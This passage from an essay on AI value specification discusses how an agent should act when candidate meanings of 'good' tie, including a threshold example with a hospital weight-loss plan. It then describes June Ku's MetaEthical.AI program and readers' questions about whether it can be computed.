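A philosopher can conclude that a word is indeterminate or refers to nothing and stop, but an agent still has to act, and waiting is one of its actions. If a medical AI can't decide whether it would be good to keep a patient sedated, the patient's condition will change while it thinks.

The agent's task is easier in one way. It doesn't need to know which of the tied candidates is right if they all lead to the same choice among the options it has.

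When a tie does affect its options, the agent needs a rule for how to act. Armstrong suggests giving an AI some broad prohibitions, such as one against slavery, that become stricter as the world becomes less like the training environment. In very strange situations, the AI would have to satisfy something close to the least favourable natural reading of each prohibition. This is safer than maximising the plain average, as the prudent CoinRun agent did.

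But a bad candidate can then rule out good plans. Suppose candidate C says that heavier things are better. C scores 2 out of 7, because an object's weight doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or vary without some other difference. A hospital plans to help overweight patients lose weight. The plan is worth 4 under A, 4 under B and −1 under C, while doing nothing is worth 0 under all three. If the agent goes by the worst reading, it does nothing. A threshold of 4 would exclude C and allow the plan, but a threshold of 6.5 would also exclude A and B, leaving the agent with no way to judge the plan. A cautious rule for ties therefore needs a well-chosen threshold, and the scores it applies to need weights.

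### An interpreter written as a program

MetaEthical.AI, which June Ku published in 2019, is the most direct attempt to write the whole procedure as code. Ku describes it as a formal theory of how thoughts get their content and of what makes something right, with a goal for an AI based on that theory. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. Its main steps are as follows.

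1. For each brain, find the decision algorithm it implements, a description in terms of beliefs, preferences and ways of deciding. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure. It should also summarise the person's behaviour compactly and make the person as coherent and rational as possible.
2. Work out what the person's thoughts refer to. Sensory states refer to their own occurrence, and other thoughts refer by their logical and causal relations to those states.
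3. Consider how the person's values might develop. Combine the results, giving more weight to developments that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and less to those that distort the person's values in unrelated ways.

The second step is close to Lewis's method, with sensory states in place of the words that people already understand. A purely structural description can have unintended interpretations, as with Smith's colour words. Ku's version is partly protected because the relations must be causal in a model of the actual world.

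MetaEthical.AI goes further than the other methods in filling in the role. It starts with the whole system of beliefs and motives that includes a person's idea of "good", so the link between judging and wanting is there from the beginning. It also takes some of the weights from the person's own standards, where the other methods would leave them to an engineer. Some weights must still be chosen, because a more compact description of someone may make them look less rational, and the program's first step needs a way to trade off compactness against rationality.

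The program does less to handle empty terms and ties. It could presumably find that a system implements no decision algorithm and so has no values to interpret, but that is different from finding that a person has values while their word "good" refers to nothing. The third step combines the possible developments of a person's values, so it deals with conflicts between them by weighting rather than by leaving the question open.

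One reader expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, and suggested the step that finds each person's rational values as an example. Ku replied that the only uncomputable part Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and that an approximation could replace it. In principle, one could compute the rest by examining how a brain would respond to every possible input, though this would take an absurdly long time. Another reader compared the project to AIXI, which is useless in practice but may still serve as an ideal.

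Ku also wants a way to check whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program, and perhaps to correct the theory if it doesn't. That would be a best-fit test of the program itself. Ku expects others to replace parts of the theory, and hopes this will be more like replacing Newtonian mechanics than replacing phlogiston. When Ku announced the project, about 42% of its procedures had an automated test. These were mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.
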